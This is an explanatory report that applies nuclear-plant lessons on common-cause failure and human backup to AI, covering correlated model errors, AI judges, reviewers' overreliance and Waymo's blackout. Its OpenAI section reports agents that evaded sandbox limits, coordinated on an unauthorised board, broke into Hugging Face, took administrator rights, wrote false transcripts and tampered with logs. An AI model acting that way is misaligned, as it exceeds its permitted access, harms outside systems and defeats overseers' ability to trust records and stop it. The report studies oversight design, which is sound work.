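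The exchange records seven complete failures of circuit breakers in more than 26,000 group-years. Its members found that complete failures come mostly from human actions in designing or operating equipment, and less from manufacturing faults. Salem's neglected breakers fit that finding. People can cause a common-cause failure as well as serve as the backup when it happens, though these are usually different people acting at different times.

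### How plants found the failures

Liu and Ma searched US reports from 2016 to 2023 and found 43 digital events, 23 from hardware and 20 from software. Staff discovered about two-thirds of them during normal operation and about a quarter during tests.

These proportions would be a poor guide to a hidden defect in a protection system. The systems that failed most often in this group were turbine and feedwater controls, which run all the time, so a fault soon shows. Only about one event in eight involved the reactor protection system or the equipment that starts emergency systems. These operate only on demand, which may not come for years, so a defect can stay hidden until a test or an accident reveals it. A test revealed the defect at Turkey Point, and Salem's second failure was discovered during a real demand.

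A search of an industry database covering 1997 to 2023 found 636 possible digital failures. More than half were in radiation monitors and plant process computers, and another 21 were in the displays that summarise the plant's safety condition. Most analysts leave these systems out of a plant's risk model because the systems do not start pumps or drop control rods. But a crew backing up the protection system may need them to find out that it has failed.

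A 2019 European study described two similar events in which overloaded processors blanked the screens at the operators' workstations, and the crews had to transfer control by hand. Years after installing the relays that controlled an emergency diesel generator, staff at another plant discovered that the relays contained software and so might share a defect. An assessment that started from a list of the plant's digital equipment would have missed these relays.

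Few of the records explain failures well. In the industry database, the cause was unknown for 88 percent of hardware failures and 61 percent of software failures. Korsah, Cetiner and colleagues had met a similar obstacle when they searched seven databases from nuclear and other industries for *Investigation of Digital Instrumentation and Control System Failure Modes*. According to *Computer-based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Project*, an earlier Nuclear Energy Agency project pooled reports because most countries had too few faults to learn much on their own.

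### Why the records give no success rate

Calculating how often operators succeed as a backup requires knowing how many times they had to act and how many times they did so correctly and in time. The event reports contain neither number. Plant staff report only the failures that somebody noticed, and Salem's first failure nearly escaped notice because the operators acted so promptly. If operators trip a reactor a few seconds before the automatic signal would have arrived, plant staff may never learn whether the automatic trip would have worked.

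If both trips at Salem and the two Swedish events are counted as four successes out of four, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 53 percent, even if the events were a random sample. They are not a random sample, since they became known partly because of how they ended. At Salem on 22 February, the operators were responding to falling water levels and did not know that the automatic trip had failed, so that event is not evidence that people notice a silent failure.

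The count of equipment failures has the same gap, because the industry database records demands and running hours for pumps, valves and generators but not for software. EPRI pointed out that the reports also omit the many occasions when digital equipment worked. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) write in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* that the reliability of these systems remains hard to quantify because operating experience is limited and classification is inconsistent.

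The cases are good evidence about what a human backup needs. At Salem, one press of a switch sent a signal to two devices, and only one of them worked. Without that device, the operators' skill would have made little difference. At Three Mile Island, the controls worked, but the operators misunderstood what was happening. A plant needs both working controls and operators who understand its condition.

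Liu and Ma recommend that plants start reporting demands and running hours for digital components, which would help estimate how often the equipment fails. To learn how often operators succeed, plants would also have to record each time an operator acted in place of an automatic system, along with the times of the automatic and manual signals. Salem's computer printed both signal times in 1983, but nobody compared them until four days later.

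## Experiments on shared errors among AI models and the people who check them

A worn latch at Salem could stop the automatic trip without impairing the operators' judgement. But a person who checks an AI model's work may fail along with the model, either because both find the same cases hard or because the person believes what the model wrote. How much protection the person adds depends on how often they err on the cases the model gets wrong. Researchers began measuring shared errors among human programmers in the 1980s and have since done the same for AI models.

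### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority output is used. The method's claimed reliability depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson reported a large test of that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

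Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, based on fifteen conditions, most of them geometric. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

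The programs then ran on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge, not the specification. The common faults they had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so programmers who had never met made the same mistakes.

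### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students attacked the study. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered the critics' objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after the study was first published.

The critics said that the students had followed no rigorous development method, that 200 tests were too few for critical software, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In UCLA's own experiment, six programs in six languages had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

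Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults does not test whether programs fail independently. Two different mistakes, in unrelated parts of two programs, can still cause both to fail on the same input. They found no sign that UCLA had checked how often its programs failed together. UCLA's specification was 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their best evidence was a NASA experiment in which four universities produced 20 programs, which also did not fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, had worked on that experiment.

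The critics were right that student programs of a few hundred lines may not represent industrial software, and the 1986 paper limits its conclusion to one application. But the critics had no measurements that contradicted the result.

Voting still helped a great deal. A single program failed on an average of 0.07 percent of inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on about 0.004 percent. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on only about 0.0001 percent, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of the extra versions.

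Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems need. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million runs, and confirming a rate that low with 95 percent confidence would take about 300 million runs without a joint failure.

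### AI agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents. They produced 69 programs using five tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 acceptance tests.

| | Knight and Leveson | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Students | AI coding agents |
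| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs, and in 87 of those 121, the two programs came from different tools. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

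Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. It helped most when a trio included the one very bad program, because the other two outvoted it. But the worst trios still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their programs were wrong on each of those inputs.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems. On average, 66 percent of the program pairs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. The figure was 72 percent for inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from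 the same model, that share was only 24 percent. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.

### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice questions let researchers compare many more models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered incorrectly. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On another with 349 models, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

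This measure does not show how often both models are wrong, which also depends on their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so they match on 82 percent by chance. The measure compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that is possible:

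similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models match on 91 percent of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full version also accounts for which wrong answers the models tend to give and how confident they are. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

Shared errors weaken the case for having one AI model check another, because a judge that shares a misconception will mark the wrong answer as right. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 percent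 against 41 percent.

The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, shows how shared errors affect majority voting. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

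In one study, pairs of models that wrote more alike also shared more errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the open-ended writing of 38 models by how well a compression program could shorten two texts together, which reveals shared patterns. They then measured shared errors on ten other benchmarks, after subtracting the agreement expected from wrong answers that models in general tend to give. The remainder averaged 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Differences in the meaning of the texts barely predicted it. A designer could use such a test to choose a second model, though the two would still share the errors common to models in general.

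### How much a second checker misses

Suppose that an AI model is wrong in a fraction *e*₁ of cases and a checker in a fraction *e*₂. The correlation between their errors, ρ, is 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases and 0 if they fail independently. The chance that both are wrong is

P(both fail) = *e*₁*e*₂ + ρ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If each is wrong 5 percent of the time, the first term is 0.25 percent. At a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds 1.425 percentage points, so both are wrong in about 1.7 percent of cases, nearly seven times the rate with no correlation.

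*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports measured correlations between AI judges choosing the better of two answers. The average was 0.42 for leading models from different companies, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker one with openly available weights. The table shows what those correlations would mean for two checkers that each have a 5 percent error rate.

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the first one's errors that the second misses |
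|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.07 | 0.6% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 34% |
| 0.42 | 2.2% | 45% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

The last column corresponds to the operator's chance of failure once the digital system has failed, which is the figure required for a plant's risk model. It is easier to interpret than the correlation, which can look small when the two error rates differ. If the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases and the checker in 20 percent, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.2, and at that value the checker misses every error the AI makes.

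Both checkers in the table have the same accuracy, but in practice the more independent checker is often less accurate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that the most independent group of judges did not always produce the most accurate vote.

### Many copies, few independent votes

A group of *N* voters whose errors have an average correlation ρ is worth roughly

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) uses this formula for repeated answers from a single model, and reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97. Ten answers from one model are therefore worth 1.7 independent votes at best and barely more than one at worst.

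Even this formula can overstate how safe a large group is. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models were all wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3 percent. Fifteen independent models would all be wrong on only about one question in 33,000, even if each was wrong half the time. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs also predicted far fewer joint failures than occurred, because some questions cause every model to fail. With only 16 such questions, a few mistakes in the answer key would change the figure considerably. Still, the pattern resembles the failures caused by a hidden defect in a protection system.

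### Do people make the same mistakes as the models?

If people fail on different cases from AI models, a human reviewer could be more useful than another model with the same accuracy. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from image recognition. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used an earlier form of the similarity measure described above to compare people with image-classifying programs. Programs of different designs reportedly made very similar errors, while the overlap between people's errors and programs' errors was little more than expected by chance. However, Goel and colleagues cite a 2021 follow-up in which models trained on more data made more human-like mistakes.

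Language models learn from human writing, so they could pick up human misconceptions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday reasoning and found that changing a single word could raise or lower the accuracy of both. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared human and model errors on 56 tasks where both had made mistakes. It found similar kinds of errors in similar proportions, though order effects were weaker and less consistent in the models. Neither result gives the correlation that the formula needs, because a person and a model can make the same kinds of mistakes on different cases.

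In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three older models 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The 0.77 figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said "50 percent" would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

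Spiro also compared the models' average bias on five topics with that of human forecasters. For questions settled before ChatGPT appeared, the correlation was 0.87, which might mean that the models learned human biases. For later questions, it was −0.28. With only five topics, chance could account for much of either figure. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced the human forecasts, but the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

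The human forecasts, which combined many people's estimates, were much more accurate than the models'. This result may apply more to skilled forecasters working in a group than to one person checking an AI.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Even if a person and a model would make different mistakes working separately, the model's answer can influence the person. Controlled experiments measure this influence by planting errors in the model's advice.

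In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists reportedly rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level chose the correct category about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20 percent of the time and the most experienced 46 percent.

A 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues reportedly tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half received sound advice from a language model on six written cases, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The doctors given only sound advice scored 85 percent for diagnosis, and those given some flawed advice scored 73 percent. The lower average includes three cases with sound advice, so the score on the three flawed cases was probably below 73 percent. The doctors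 could ignore the advice, and their training had covered how to evaluate it critically.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's real ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) suggests that people miss the real ones because the text sounds plausible, readers rely on mental shortcuts, and checking takes effort. A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones.

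### Judging first, and using other evidence

One remedy is to make people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues reportedly tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded their judgement first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so the procedure did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

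In a 2021 experiment with about 200 participants, Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, such as having them make their own decision first. These methods reportedly reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did, but did not eliminate it. People also tended to dislike the methods that worked best, so staff required to use them may look for ways around them.

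Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer protects a reviewer from the AI's influence, but not from mistakes they would have made anyway. It is most useful if somebody compares the two answers and investigates every disagreement. Much of the benefit could disappear if the reviewer can switch to the AI's answer without telling anyone.

Separate evidence can help with both problems because it may contradict both the AI and the reviewer's first impression. Si and colleagues reportedly had 80 people check factual claims, some with explanations written by ChatGPT and some with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Those with the explanations worked faster but tended to believe them even when they were wrong. People given both did no better than those with the passages alone. Adding sources to a persuasive answer may therefore help little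 unless people examine the sources first.

### When a reviewer counts as a different kind of checker

The case for using people as the diverse backup is strongest when they can see the original material. A doctor who examines the scan or a lawyer who reads the contract has information that did not pass through the AI, and brings knowledge and habits that another model may lack. But if the lawyer sees only the AI's summary and the AI left out a clause, the lawyer can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. The students had the same problem when their display calculated some readings from others, which hid a broken sensor.

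Access to the original is not enough if the reviewer seldom looks at it. Suppose an AI handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer who judges every case independently, with a 5 percent error rate, misses two or three of those 50 mistakes. A second reviewer, equally accurate when working independently, copies the AI's answer in three out of ten cases, chosen at random. The second reviewer misses about 17 of the 50, the same number as if the reviewer's errors and the AI's had a correlation of 0.3.

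Both reviewers are right 95 percent of the time, so an audit of their overall accuracy would not distinguish them. The difference appears only in the cases the AI gets wrong. An organisation can measure it by planting realistic errors in the AI's output without warning the reviewers, and counting how many each one catches.

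## Human backup in deployed AI, judged by the nuclear conditions

Someone who reviews an AI's answers one at a time can usually set the pace. When hundreds of copies go wrong together, the people who step in have to work against a clock, as a reactor crew does. The NRC's conditions for a manual action translate into seven questions about any AI deployment that relies on people as its backup:

1. Does the design assume that many copies can fail together?
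2. Does anyone know how long people have before it is too late to act?
3. Can people see what is happening from a source that the AI does not supply?
4. Do their controls work without the AI's cooperation?
5. Are enough trained people on duty for a joint failure, as well as for a normal day?
6. Has anyone timed a takeover in a realistic test with failures injected?
7. Does the organisation maintain the skill and test it again when the system changes?

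Neither company in the two cases below had to meet such a standard, and neither event threatened harm on the scale of a reactor accident. But in both events, many units needed human attention at once, and the records show when people gave it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, which carry out long computer tasks by themselves, and meant to keep them off the internet and mostly apart from one another. Many agents got around these restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. No human directed this, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

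*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to noze's summary of the report, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and about 700 joined the attack.

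The attack came mainly from agents running one research model, so they shared whatever tendencies its training had produced. They also shared a trigger: 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Redundant protection equipment can fail together for the same two reasons, but the agents could also pass aims and discoveries to each other, so a failure that began in one could spread.

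The dates on which people noticed and acted come from OpenAI's post, a longer technical report by OpenAI, and Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026):

| Date | What people saw or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; responders trace it to the evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
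| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the runs |
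| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and starts to contain it |

OpenAI's staff received an alert 23 days before they contained the agents, and one team had seen part of the problem a month before that. On 27 June the responders found the source of the activity but judged that the run could continue, so slow reactions do not explain the delay. One possible reason is that the evaluation asked agents to attack software, so signs of an attack looked like part of the exercise.

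In early July, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Staff repaired the damaged service and the evaluations resumed, much as Salem restarted its reactor after its breakers first failed. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

Staff could still stop the runs once they decided to. However, agents had by then gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's research clusters, so after a longer delay staff might not have been able to rely on the controls. The records were already unreliable. According to noze, 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined were false, and Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents tried to tamper with logs. A responder who relied only on the agents' own records would have been like an operator whose displays run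 on the failed computers.

Hugging Face's staff acted sooner, although they knew less. They ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from an AI model that anyone can download, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. They could do this from their own side without knowing whose agents were responsible.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

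On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced this check out of caution during early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

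According to Waymo's filing to the California regulator (2026), some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though some of these had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA (2026), the city's transportation authority, both reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops.

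SFCTA reports that the smaller number of cars still delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, which supports his view. Asking for help was a sensible precaution for a single car, but every car had the same rule, and the blackout triggered it across a large part of the city at once.

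According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks. This put the cars' contact with remote staff at risk. As in the earlier feedwater example with misleading displays, the event that created the need for human help may also have made that help harder to give.

Waymo had about five hours between the time the first traffic signals went dark and the surge in requests from its cars. It began calling some cars back at about 3 p.m. because its own buildings had lost power, but nobody seems to have foreseen that the requests would soon exceed what the staff could answer. The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a blackout area so that cars there ask less often.

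### When hundreds of units need help together

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help at the same time.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help 1 percent of the time, so that 30 need it on average. If the cars' needs are independent, the number has a standard deviation of about 5, and a staff of 70 will almost never fall short. With a correlation ρ between any two cars, the standard deviation is

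√(*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ])

where *N* is the number of cars and *p* is the share of time that each needs help. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation to about 30, and a demand for 70 workers is then just over one standard deviation above the average. A company that planned from months without a major outage could conclude that it had more than twice the staff it needed.

If *N* cars stop at the same moment and *c* workers each take *s* minutes per car, the last car gets its answer after *s* × *N*/*c* minutes, with *N*/*c* rounded up. With 70 workers:

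| Cars needing help | 30 seconds each | 2 minutes each | 20 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 140 | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 800 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes | 4 hours |
| 3,000 | 22 minutes | 1 hour 26 minutes | 14 hours 20 minutes |

The last column is plausible for cars that need more than a quick confirmation. Futurism reports that calls from the city's traffic management centre to Waymo about stopped cars have averaged about 20 minutes.

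In a blackout, a car that gets its answer soon reaches another dark signal and may ask again. Suppose it drives for *d* minutes between requests and waits *w* minutes for a worker. It then asks once every *d* + *w* + *s* minutes, while a fully occupied staff completes *c*/*s* requests a minute. In a steady state the two rates match, which gives

*w* = *Ns*/*c* − *d* − *s*

A negative result means the staff have time to spare. If 800 cars each ask for help every five minutes and 70 workers do nothing but answer them, the wait is about 13 seconds when each request takes half a minute to handle. If confusing junctions double the handling time to one minute, the wait grows to almost five and a half minutes. Staff can therefore seem to be coping shortly before they fall far behind.

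If the cars sent requests half as often, once every ten minutes of driving, the longer wait would fall to about 26 seconds. Achieving the same wait by hiring would take about 124 workers instead of 70. Waymo's change to how its cars behave in a blackout is therefore a reasonable first remedy, but it also removes the human check that came with each request the cars no longer send.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, found that all of them refused to disclose how often their remote staff help cars. At a city hearing in March 2026, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said that the company analyses demand in detail and can add remote staff to match. But the previous December, requests had outpaced the staff for nearly an hour before Waymo suspended the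 service. At the hearing, the company's representatives could not say how many people it had added for surges.

A single command to the whole fleet avoids the queue. Waymo used one when it directed its cars to pull over and park. The NRC's requirement for system-level backup controls serves a similar purpose.

### A stopped car is not always safe

People have more time to help if the machine can first put itself in a safe state. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars often pull over if they lose timely contact with remote staff. The office pointed out that this assumes a car can leave the road without help.

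On 31 March 2026 at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected fault triggered safety stops, which left some passengers stranded on an expressway. Stops meant to make each car safe therefore left people in moving traffic. Gioino (2026) reports that there were minor collisions but no injuries, and that some passengers were stuck for up to two hours. This was closer to a nuclear common-cause failure than the San Francisco case was, because the suspected fault lay in the company's own system.

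In San Francisco, stopped cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observed that clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first. That is difficult if the remote staff treat each car as a separate problem.

Waymo's remote staff also lack a control that bypasses the software. They give advice when a car requests it, and the car's software can reject it. The companies present this as protection against human error, although Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote worker. In nuclear terms, the advice enters the control chain upstream of the software, which may be the part that has failed. If the software is at fault, someone has to override it or move the car manually. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks did this for 62 cars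 during the blackout, and first responders did it for two.

California has since turned some of these conditions into rules. Under regulations adopted in April 2026 and described in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must:

- answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds
- direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order
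- give first responders access to a manual override
- meet standards for the qualifications and training of remote staff

The 53-minute wait in December was more than a hundred times the new limit. Setting a limit does not show that a company can meet it when calls come in from across the city at once. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argued that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-authors had already proposed in 2025 that companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Such an exercise would be the closest equivalent to the NRC's full simulator test, especially if it also cut the phone network and removed some of the staff.

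Such an exercise would need to cover several kinds of emergency, because a change that helps cars cross dark junctions does not help them cross flooded ones. In November 2026 Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after cars stalled during heavy rain and flooding, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

### The answers side by side

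| Question | OpenAI, July 2026 | Waymo, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint failure assumed? | No; agents on separate tasks shared an internal service | Only on a smaller scale |
| Time available known? | No published limit | No published limit |
| Independent information? | Partly; security alerts worked, but some agent records were false | Partly; the city saw the blocked streets but had trouble reaching Waymo |
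| Controls that bypass the AI? | Yes; staff could stop the runs | Partly; crews could move cars by hand |
| Enough trained people? | Unclear; those who knew most did not make the decisions | No, once requests surged |
| Takeover timed with failures injected? | No published test | No published test |
| Skill maintained? | OpenAI is reorganising its incident response | Waymo has increased training for hotline staff |

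The two companies needed different remedies. More staff might have helped Waymo, but people at OpenAI had seen the warning and decided to continue. A drill with unexpected failures could have exposed either weakness beforehand by showing how quickly the queue grew or whether an alert reached someone with the authority and knowledge to act on it.

### What regulators ask of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to:

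- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second person adds less protection if both start from the same misleading suggestion.

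These duties relate to independent information, controls and training. Article 14 does not require anyone to establish how long people have to act, determine how many must be on duty if every copy fails, or time their response. Standards could add these requirements under the word "effectively", and a separate article on robustness mentions backup and fail-safe plans.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date reportedly applies to systems used in listed areas such as employment, and the later date to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

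Article 14 would not apply directly to either case even if they had happened in Europe. The Act leaves road vehicles largely to separate legislation and exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market.

In 2024 the American, British and Canadian nuclear regulators reportedly published a joint paper of principles for AI in nuclear applications. The paper reportedly ranks uses by how autonomous the AI is and how serious its failure would be, starts from existing engineering principles such as defence in depth, and treats the division of work between people and AI as a question for human-factors specialists. It is advice and does not change the rules for crediting an operator.

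### Arguments for and against relying on people

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Reuters that remote staff exist for moments when the system does not respond as it should. She wants the US government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Her argument is strongest where harm builds slowly, the machine can wait safely, and the action people must take is simple. If several AI systems that screen loan applications start making the same error, a bank can stop them with one instruction and hold the applications while staff investigate. People can also handle events that no designer foresaw, as the Swedish operators did in 2013.

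OpenAI drew a different lesson from its own incident and called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The agents compromised Hugging Face's systems over three days, and a faster attack could leave people no time to respond. But between May and July, OpenAI lost weeks to misjudgement and poor communication. A quicker alarm might not have prevented those delays, whereas an automatic stop would have removed the choice to continue.

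That remedy could also fail from a common cause. OpenAI plans to use much more computing power to monitor what its models write as they reason, but if the monitor is a similar model, it may miss the same things. OpenAI also improved its monitoring methods with the incident in mind, so their success in finding this behaviour afterwards is weak evidence that they would catch the next case. OpenAI's technical report recommends that measures for prevention, detection and mitigation be independent of one another, which is close to the nuclear idea of diversity.

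Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reportedly argued that people often cannot provide the oversight that policies ask of them, and that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable. He reportedly proposed making agencies produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt the system. The NRC requires much the same of a plant that wants credit for a manual action, so Green's objection applies mainly to human backup that nobody has tested.

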